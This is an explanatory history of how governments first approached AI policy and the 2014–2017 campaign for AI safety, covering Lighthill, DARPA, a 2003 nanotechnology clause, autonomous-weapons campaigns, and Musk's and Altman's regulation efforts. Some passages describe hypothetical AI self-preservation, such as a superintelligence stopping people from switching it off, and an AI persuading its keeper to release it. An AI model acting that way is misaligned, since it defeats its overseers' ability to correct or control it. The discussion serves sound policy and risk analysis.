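# How governments first engaged with AI policy, and the early campaign for AI safety

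## What had governments done about AI before the safety campaign began?

In the early campaign for AI safety, mostly between 2014 and 2017, a small number of technology founders, philosophers and researchers tried to persuade governments that artificial intelligence might become dangerous and that officials should prepare for it. Some asked for regulation. The US government responded with meetings, workshops and reports. Governments had already been funding AI research since the field's early decades and wanted to use its products in their armies. In 2003, the US Congress passed a law that mentioned the possibility of machines more intelligent than people.

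### The terms

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. People worried about such harm long before the campaign began. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good's remark, a few years later, that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The first organisation in the field, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in 2000.

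Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People can care about AI safety without believing that AI poses an existential risk, because safety also covers smaller problems, such as a fault in the software that brakes a car.

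Self-driving cars also illustrate sector regulation. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls, while the states decide who may drive. When software replaces the driver, these bodies have to adapt their rules, but the government doesn't need to create a new regulator. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) started from the idea that where a risk falls under existing rules, officials should first ask whether those rules already deal with it.

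A general-purpose model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, fits this scheme badly. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses, so a dozen regulators might each be responsible for some of its uses, while other uses would have no regulator. Some of the harms people fear could also occur before anyone uses the product, for example if a thief copied the model or its developers lost control of it in the laboratory. Development regulation sets rules for building powerful AI, whatever its purpose, such as requiring a permit before training a very large model. No country had such rules in 2014, and they were hard to argue for because the systems they would have covered did not yet exist.

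### Paying for AI, and wanting it for war

The best-known case of a government changing its mind about AI was about research funding, not danger. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding which requests to fund.

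Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey was published with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. The most damaging part of the survey was the way it divided the field. Lighthill put practical automation, such as machines that read printed characters, in one category and computer models of the brain and nervous system in another. He thought both had clear aims, but that automation had more in common with control engineering, and brain modelling with neurobiology, than either had with the other. The case for AI as a single field therefore rested on the work in between, chiefly building robots. He found the progress there most disappointing and good reasons to fund it hard to identify.

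An overview published with the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment, including the funding body, that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a large programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982. The overview is a retrospective account that gives no budget figures and reports that research continued in the meantime, so it is uncertain how much the Lighthill report alone set the field back. Still, the episode shows that a government could slow AI research without passing any rules, as long as it was funding the work. By 2014, much of the leading work had moved into companies such as Google, so withholding grants would have had far less effect.

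In the United States, much of the money was military. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over the next decade on faster computers and machine intelligence. Japan had recently started a large computing programme, which helped DARPA win support for the initiative. DARPA also won support by promising the Army a vehicle that would drive itself across country, the Air Force an electronic co-pilot, and the Navy a system to help run a battle around an aircraft carrier.

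Some people in computing objected to DARPA's plan. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto who feared nuclear war. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of the plan in 1984. They argued that large programs always contain errors, and that engineers find many of them only by running the program under real conditions, which nobody can do for a nuclear war. They thought adding AI would not help, because an AI program can handle only what its designers foresaw, and battles are full of unforeseen events. DARPA's planners had written that missile defence might leave so little time that people would have to rely almost completely on automated systems. The critics thought this was the situation in which there was least reason to trust such systems.

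These were AI safety arguments, though they weren't called that. The fear was that machines would be too stupid for the job, not that they would become superintelligent. DARPA went ahead anyway, but abandoned the Army's vehicle before the end of the decade for performance and budget reasons.

### A clause in a nanotechnology law

Congress first took notice of machines beyond human ability in April 2003, at a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The transcript is the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, had read the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to build a superhuman intelligence within about thirty years by reverse-engineering the brain. Tiny machines might make that possible, so Sherman raised the subject and, as his time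 ran out, asked each witness how many years away such an intelligence was.

Kurzweil said 26 years, and Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said 45. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes advanced nanotechnology, said 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question had come up. The political theorist Langdon Winner hoped the answer was never, and wondered why public money should go towards a race of "post-humans".

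Sherman soon overstated how much the experts agreed. In a speech he later updated in *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), he reported a consensus estimate of roughly 25 years, though only two of the four had said something like that. He had also invited them to choose a date too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

The hearing led to a change in the bill. On 1 May the committee adopted an amendment by Sherman under which research on the social and ethical side of nanotechnology would cover the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) and SpaceNews. The committee voted down a second Sherman amendment, which would have reserved 5 percent of the nanotechnology research budget for such work, a figure that had come up at the hearing.

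The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 later that month and debated a compromise with the Senate in November. In that debate, the committee's senior Democrat, Ralph Hall, credited Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas with championing the provisions on societal concerns (*21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, Congressional Record, 2003). The act became law on 3 December 2003.

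Its wording is now in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018). The national nanotechnology programme must ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns receive consideration, and among these Congress listed the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause goes on to prescribe how:

- a research programme to identify such concerns, with wide circulation of the results;
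- work on them at the nanotechnology research centres that the act set up;
- as far as possible, the joining of that work to the technical research itself;
- regular public discussion, for example through citizens' panels.

A separate section ordered a one-time study of whether the responsible development of nanotechnology required standards, guidelines or strategies. The National Research Council, the working arm of the national academies, was to conduct the study. Its listed topics included self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

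The duty was narrow, because it fell on a research programme and covered AI only where nanotechnology helped to make it. A company that built a powerful AI from ordinary chips and software had no obligation under the act, and nobody had the power to stop or inspect anything.

Even the study produced nothing on AI. In the preface to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the committee said it had discussed the more futuristic topics, including AI, and decided that assessing the need for standards there would be "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address real risks and leave perceived ones aside, so the chapter on responsible development concentrated on whether nanoparticles are poisonous. That choice was defensible, since there was animal evidence on toxicity and no evidence of any kind on superhuman AI. But Congress had asked for an answer about AI and got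 none, and the committee proposed no date or sign of progress at which someone should ask again. According to the same chapter, 3.7 percent of the nanotechnology budget in the 2006 fiscal year was for health and environmental research and another 4 percent was for ethical, legal and social questions, together more than Sherman had tried and failed to get.

Sherman kept raising the subject, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. The first bomb came six years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and he expected more warning this time unless people wasted it. He also said he had urged DARPA to build computers that were as useful as possible but had no self-awareness, "or at least ambition", by which he meant a drive to survive and to change the world in order to do so. He suggested that people could then pause and decide whether they wanted a more intelligent species at all. Campaigners asked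 for something similar years later. The text, revised in 2013, is a politician's account of his own foresight and includes no reply from DARPA.

### What AI researchers thought

The National Research Council's committee members came from nanotechnology and neighbouring fields, but AI specialists soon looked at the question themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term futures. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) described the panel's three teams, which covered near-term opportunities and concerns, the more speculative long term, and law and ethics. The panel met at Asilomar in California, in imitation of the 1975 meeting there where biologists agreed on safety rules for their work on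 recombinant DNA.

The panel produced no comparable rules. The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described general scepticism that AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate, in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Its members also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which became the subject of much of the later work on AI safety.

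The 25 participants listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included many of the field's best-known researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Barbara Grosz, and an official in 2009 could hardly have found better advice on the state of the art. But they were judging their own field, and those who had raised the alarm were not among them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some five years later, Bart Selman, the other chair, recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped"; it wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. That view had rested on the pace of progress in 2009, and by the time of the slides a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

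### The first demand for a ban

The first uses of AI that campaigners asked governments to prohibit were military. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a pre-emptive ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They argued that such weapons could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for an unlawful killing.

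Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some systems, such as human-supervised missile defences, could go through the normal approval process. Most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own needed approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before use. The policy did not ban these weapons, since those officials could approve them, and the word "appropriate" gave them wide discretion. But it was a binding rule on the development of one kind of AI, and the Pentagon could impose it because it was the buyer.

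A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The following month Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged countries to halt work on autonomous weapons while they discussed the matter. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss these weapons. This treaty suited the campaigners because in 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. But it works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

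The first meeting of experts, held in Geneva in May 2014, was informal and had no mandate to negotiate, and only a handful of states called for a ban. Even so, governments were discussing the issue at the UN only about eighteen months after two non-governmental groups published a report on it. Unlike people worried about superintelligence, the campaigners had a specific weapon to object to and an existing treaty under which to raise it.

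### Who in Washington could act

Two White House bodies would become responsible for AI policy. Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which the director of OSTP manages, coordinates research policy across the federal agencies. The 2003 act had put the NSTC in charge of the nanotechnology programme, including Sherman's clause.

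Both bodies can call meetings, write reports, set goals for federal research and help to shape budgets, but neither can make a binding rule for a private company, license a product or fine anyone. Congress has given agencies such powers over particular things, such as cars, aircraft and medicines, but it had given no agency such powers over AI as a whole. Even after winning over the president's science adviser, an advocate of binding AI rules would have needed a new statute, or a president willing to interpret an existing one broadly.

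## Why did some people call for AI regulation in 2014 and 2015?

Superintelligence became a public issue in 2014. AI programs had begun to do things much sooner than researchers had expected, and Google had bought a laboratory that aimed to build general intelligence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had written a bestseller on why a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity. Some people who took the danger seriously concluded that governments should act, but many others, including Bostrom, wanted research first.

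### What changed

Much of the progress came from deep learning, in which a program learns from large numbers of examples by adjusting the connections in a many-layered network, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars had improved rapidly after a long period of very slow progress. He still thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and argued that people would need all of that time to prepare.

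Companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were competing for the few people who understood the new methods (McMillan, 2015, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*). On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying the British start-up DeepMind, for a reported $400 million to $500 million (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Google was also setting up an ethics board. In *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions*, a Harvard blogger who signed as C. (2014) welcomed the board but thought society should follow Google's example and do its own legal and ethical work.

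Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence*, came out the same year. Most of its ideas were not new. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, described its contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed on the margins of academic life. In an interview that September, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom summarised the central argument, that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a sufficiently capable machine pursued it fully. For example, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would have no malice, but it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and a use for their atoms. The task was therefore to find a goal that would be good for humanity and a way to give it to the first superintelligence, and nobody knew how to do either.

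Musk and Bill Gates both recommended Bostrom's book, which gave them an argument they could cite. The book probably did not start Musk's worry, since he had voiced it on television in June 2014, two months before he recommended the book on Twitter. Bostrom himself did not ask for regulation. In an interview with The Register, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), he said it was premature to involve governments in symposiums or treaties. He wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to work on the control problem, where he thought an extra million dollars would make a difference. He did not want AI research to stop and saw no prospect of stopping it.

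### The argument for acting early

The case for government action required steps beyond Bostrom's worry. Different people argued for different parts of the case, which ran roughly as follows.

1. The harm could be irreversible. After most disasters people find out what went wrong and change the rules, but a superintelligence with the wrong goal might leave nobody to do that. Bostrom argued that people could not rely on an off-switch, because a capable machine would foresee the attempt and guard against it. The main objection was that no such machine was in sight. Many prominent AI researchers found Bostrom's views implausible, Khatchadourian reported, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. One of them compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

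2. Competition discourages caution. A company that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't, so even developers who believe in the danger have a reason to hurry, and only governments can make all of them slow down. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the idea of such a race outright. "This is something you have made up," he told the writer Sam Harris in a 2018 debate, which Metz (2018) described in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful, since customers may refuse machines they don't trust.

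3. Rules made after an accident come too late. Progress might look slow and then speed up suddenly, once software could improve itself, and the necessary safety research might take decades. The main objection was that regulation was premature, because nobody could write sensible rules for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

The campaigners had a good reply to doubts that very capable AI would be built. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They argued that the chance of building very capable AI only had to be "non-negligible", and that few researchers would confidently put it lower. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. But insurance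 is worth buying only if the premium is modest. A few million dollars for research was modest, while rules that slowed a whole industry would cost far more, so the argument supports such rules less strongly.

The hiring race showed that companies were competing for staff, which is weaker evidence that competition undermines safety than a case of someone skipping a safety test to get ahead would be. But companies have a stronger commercial motive for caution when customers can see the failure, as with a car that crashes, than when the failure is a rare catastrophe whose victims are mostly not customers.

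The third step depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If progress is gradual, smaller accidents will probably come first and governments can learn from them, as they have with aircraft. Sam Altman, who argued that the change would be sudden, admitted that it might be so gradual that people would barely notice it.

### Musk calls for oversight

Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought the idea of regulation to its largest audience in 2014. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) traces his remarks through that year. In June he told the television channel CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. On 2 August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, answering an audience question at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology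 (MIT), he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to think there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level".

Musk was answering a question, and he hedged. He named no agency or law and did not explain what an overseer would examine. He then compared AI researchers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it, and headlines repeated the comparison, as in Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Entrepreneur, in *Elon Musk*, attributed the call for oversight to a growing opinion among scientists, but Musk had been describing his own opinion, and many AI scientists disagreed with it.

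On 19 November Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had Musk to dinner with two of Facebook's leading AI researchers, and the hosts tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong about AI. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory and was at the dinner, said Musk did not change his mind. A few weeks later, Metz reported, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Musk had also invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain. His argument for oversight could still be right, but his motives were easy to question because he had invested in the industry and was hiring from it.

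### Puerto Rico, and a letter that sceptics could sign

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer organisation that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, tried to bring the two sides together. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference without journalists in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where nobody could report a talk without the speaker's permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. DeepMind's three founders were on the organising committee, along with Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference.

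On the Sunday, Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, was on the panel for a session on law the next morning. That session started with the example of self-driving cars. If the cars halved the number of road deaths, their makers could still expect thousands of lawsuits from the families of people the cars killed. Most of the session's questions were about liability and the use of AI in particular fields, such as finance and the military. The organisers scheduled no session on rules for building powerful AI.

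Most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to an institute text that Pressenza published. They had accepted an invitation to an event on this subject, so their guesses may not represent the field.

The open letter followed on 11 January. The institute's website now dates it to October 2015, but Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories that same day. A week later there were more than 4,000, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015).

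The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained as AI that does what people want it to do. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention regulation, superintelligence or extinction, but it does discuss the hope of ending disease and poverty.

In the research agenda attached to the letter, Russell and colleagues treated policy as a set of open questions. They asked which policies were worth studying and how to judge them, and suggested criteria such as whether anyone could check compliance and whether a policy would stifle desirable technology. They mentioned the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it.

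This caution explains why people with such different views signed the letter. LeCun signed less than two months after the dinner with Musk. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though he later called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Neither had to change his mind, because the letter was acceptable both to people who expected superintelligence in thirty years and to people who never expected it but wanted self-driving cars to be reliable. Half of the technical agenda was on near-term problems of that kind, and it included the 2009 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The signatories also had a practical reason to support the request, since more research on AI meant more money for their field, whereas regulation might have restricted their work.

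The letter made AI safety respectable, but its wording was so broad that it is poor evidence of what AI researchers thought about extinction and no evidence that they wanted regulation. By 2025 the same institute was calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a statement the sceptics of 2015 would have been very unlikely to sign.

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). Most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to CSER (2015).

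The institute chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications in the first round. About $6 million came from Musk, and Open Philanthropy, a funder that had recently made AI risk a priority, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Several teams worked on how AI systems could learn what people want by watching what they do. Others studied how AI could explain its decisions, or how to keep the goals of a superintelligence in line with human values. Some of the money went to policy work. A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre received $1.5 million for technical and policy research, and a study of human control over AI weapons received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

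Some people in the movement were far from asking for rules. Open Philanthropy, for example, feared that drawing attention to the field might lead to "counterproductive regulation", though on balance it expected grants like this one to make such regulation less likely.

### A letter that asked for a ban

Six months later, many of the same people did ask for a ban. On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales presented an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Robohub's press release *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015) described the letter as an effort to win United Nations support for a ban, and listed over a thousand AI and robotics researchers as signatories. Hassabis, Horvitz, Etzioni and Musk, who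 had all signed in January, were also among the signatories.

The signatories argued that if one major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, others would follow in an arms race (copy in Stop Killer Robots, 2015). They expected such weapons to be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI weapons would need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected them to become as common as Kalashnikov rifles and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. They also wanted to protect their own field, since AI weapons might tarnish it and turn the public against AI in general. As a precedent, they cited chemists and biologists, who had broadly supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

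Researchers who would not support rules on their own work could support a ban on autonomous weapons, because most of them did not want to build weapons. The ban had a specific target, and diplomats in Geneva were already discussing it. But in January, Russell and colleagues had asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, whether a ban was enforceable, and what "meaningful human control" meant. The July letter did not answer these questions.

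Governments have not agreed to the ban. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to draft an international instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations. But the convention's parties decide by consensus, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

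### Altman's proposals

Sam Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. He and Musk also approached the US government directly, with a letter they never published and, by Musk's account, a meeting with President Obama. Altman set out his own proposals publicly in two blog posts about a week apart.

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence, his term for superintelligence, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His reasons were largely those of Bostrom, whose book he praised as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

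In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, from March 2015, Altman argued that the US government "and all other governments" should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought technology was generally over-regulated, but made an exception where human survival was at stake. As a precedent for strong government action, he cited the US government's classification of SILEX, a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium. The regulation he proposed had five parts.

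The first was a way to observe progress. Governments would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a very capable system or already getting significant help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. This was the most practical of his ideas because it did not require solving the problem of control. However, a company that runs its own demonstration can choose what to show.

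Next came development safeguards, which would apply beyond "a certain checkpoint" that Altman did not define. He suggested three:

- developers would have to work on computers with no connection to any network;
- a person would have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement;
- outsiders would have to review parts of the code.

Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He cited thought experiments in which an AI talks its keeper into letting it out. He still thought the safeguards were worth trying, but that they would need a lot of research, if they were possible at all.

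The third part was a set of operating rules for the first superhuman system. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect other such systems under development but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman conceded that nobody knew how to implement any of this. The rules would also create a commercial problem, because a company that had spent a fortune on the most capable machine in history would have to leave it almost idle. A regulator would also have to recognise the first such system in time.

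Altman also wanted "lots of funding" for groups that complied, especially for safety research. This fit his hope that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". Later in 2015, he and Musk helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI, which might have benefited from such funding but would also have had to follow the rules. Altman's last proposal, which he was content to leave for later, was a long-term framework for living safely alongside superhuman machines, perhaps by merging with them.

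Altman thought all this would require a new agency, because the US government had, in his words, "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. He did not describe the agency's powers or staff. He expected the rules to work largely through funding, because most investors and large companies don't want to break major laws. In response to the worry that AI development would move abroad, he said a little regulation would not erase American companies' huge lead.

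Altman acknowledged that his proposals were not nearly specific enough and presented them as the start of a conversation. He did not ask for licensing, although he came close by proposing conditions that developers must meet before going past a checkpoint.

Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of the two posts, "especially" Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who helped Open Philanthropy assess the applications for Musk's grants and later co-founded Anthropic. The others included Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Altman did not say what any of them thought of the proposals.

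## What happened when Musk and Altman took the case to government?

In March 2015, Sam Altman published his plan for regulating AI and asked Elon Musk to help him write an open letter to the US government on the subject. In May, Musk met President Obama and, by his own account, warned him about AI. Neither effort led to any regulation. By December, the two men had founded OpenAI. In 2017, Musk appealed to politicians again, this time at a meeting of state governors.

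Much of the evidence for 2015 comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which reached trial in April 2026. When he sued in February 2024, Musk owned a rival company, xAI, and stood to benefit from being seen as the man who had tried to protect the public. But the case also made public emails from 2015, which are better evidence than anything either man has said since because they weren't written with a jury in mind.

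### The regulation letter

Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, alleged that Altman approached him in March, after the blog post on regulation, and that they began preparing a letter and looking for influential people in technology to sign it. Musk (2025), in *Second Amended Complaint*, dated the approach to early March and described it as the first step in a scheme to win his money. The emails don't show whether Altman had that motive. He was also arguing for regulation in public at the time, which suggests that he wasn't doing it only to win Musk's money.

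In April Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, told Musk that he had heard from several people about a letter to the president calling for the regulation of AI. Musk replied that regulation, if done well, "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". Without oversight to reassure the public, he argued, an AI might cause great harm and the authorities might then ban AI research as dangerous.

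In public, in October 2014, Musk had talked about AI as an existential threat. To Hassabis he instead described an accident that people would survive and then overreact to with a ban, and he offered regulation as a way to protect the industry. This was a sensible argument to make to someone who ran an AI company, and it does hold in some industries. People board aircraft partly because a regulator has checked them, for example. But regulation only protects an industry in this way if the rules prevent the accident, and nobody had yet worked out what such rules would be for AI.

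By June Altman wanted to delay what he called "the regulation letter". On the 24th he emailed Musk a plan for a new AI laboratory, and at the end he proposed holding the letter until the laboratory was under way. He would then release it himself, with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk off the list of signatories, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all". The full exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and was later an exhibit at the trial. Altman and Musk had started on the letter before there was any plan for a laboratory, although Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, took Altman to mean that the laboratory would write it.

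Waiting made some tactical sense, because critics would have found it harder to dismiss a letter from people who were building AI themselves. But it also meant that the two men would ask for rules only once they had a place in the industry. That invites suspicion of regulatory capture, where regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. The email contains no sign that Altman intended this.

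Altman seems never to have released the letter. No copy has surfaced, so its proposals are unclear, although his blog post is a reasonable guide to them. The announcement of OpenAI on 11 December 2015 did not mention regulation.

In his first complaint, Musk nevertheless alleged that the letter came out on 28 October 2015 with more than eleven thousand signatures, including his own, Stephen Hawking's and Steve Wozniak's. He was describing a different letter, the call for research published in January, about two months before Altman approached him. The Future of Life Institute's website gives that letter the same wrong date and counts 11,251 signatures, and whoever drafted the complaint probably took both from there. The signatories did not address it to any government. Hassabis was one of them, so he is unlikely to have asked Musk about it as a rumour in April.

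Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* repeated the mistake, describing the OpenAI founders' first public act as an open letter, signed by 11,000 people, that urged the US government to regulate. In the later complaint, Musk dropped the claim that the letter had been published. In both versions of the complaint, he quoted Altman's June email at some length but left out the passage about holding the letter back, which he had agreed to.

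### Google's ethics board

Five days after asking Musk about the letter, Hassabis announced the first meeting of the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Google had asked Musk to join, and he offered to host the meeting at SpaceX. Musk alleged in his first complaint that the board was not serious and that Google meant it as a "façade" to slow down regulation.

An extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published in Time, gives a similar account. Isaacson called the body a "safety council" and wrote that it met only once. Those present included Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman. Musk came away thinking the council was worthless.

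If the board met only once, Musk was right that it did little. His claim about Google's motive is much weaker. The five days are suggestive, but Google had promised the board in January 2014, long before the letter to the president was drafted, and Musk offered no document in which someone at Google connected the board to the letter. The board might also have stopped meeting for an innocent reason. By December both Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Google could hardly have kept discussing DeepMind's work in front of them.

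### What did Musk tell Obama?

Musk certainly met Obama more than once in 2015. The Obama Presidential Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* records visits by Musk to the White House on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015, and a private dinner for scientific leaders there on 23 March 2015. Fortune (2023) mentions another dinner, in San Francisco in February 2015.

Isaacson put the one-on-one meeting in May 2015, so it was probably the visit of 21 May. One of the library's photographs shows Obama at the White House with that week's issue of *Bloomberg Businessweek*, which had Musk on the cover. However, the library's description does not identify any of the visits as a private meeting or give the subject of any conversation.

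Musk is the only source for what he and Obama discussed. In an April 2023 post, he wrote that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. He told Isaacson much the same, adding that "Obama got it" but that he had realised the president would not do anything about it. In the 2024 complaint, Musk again said he had advocated regulation and felt that Obama understood the dangers. In the later complaint, he said more vaguely that he "reached out" to Obama to discuss his concerns, and that regulation never came.

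On the witness stand, Musk put more weight on the warning. He testified that he had "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI, according to Kastle FM, and that he "really just wanted to warn" the president, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He could have both warned the president and asked for regulation in that hour, so the versions are compatible, but they don't corroborate each other because they all come from Musk.

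In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, and whether any press reports or White House statements supported him. Savitt also asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation, and Musk could not say offhand, Lopatto (2026) reported. Musk had done so, including in his 2023 post about Obama.

There is some indirect support for Musk's story. Hassabis had heard in April that Musk was drafting a letter to the president. If he was, he would very likely have raised the subject when he met the president alone a month later. Musk had also publicly called for oversight the previous autumn. So he probably brought up AI, and it is fairly likely that he asked for regulation. There is no such support for the claim that Obama "got it".

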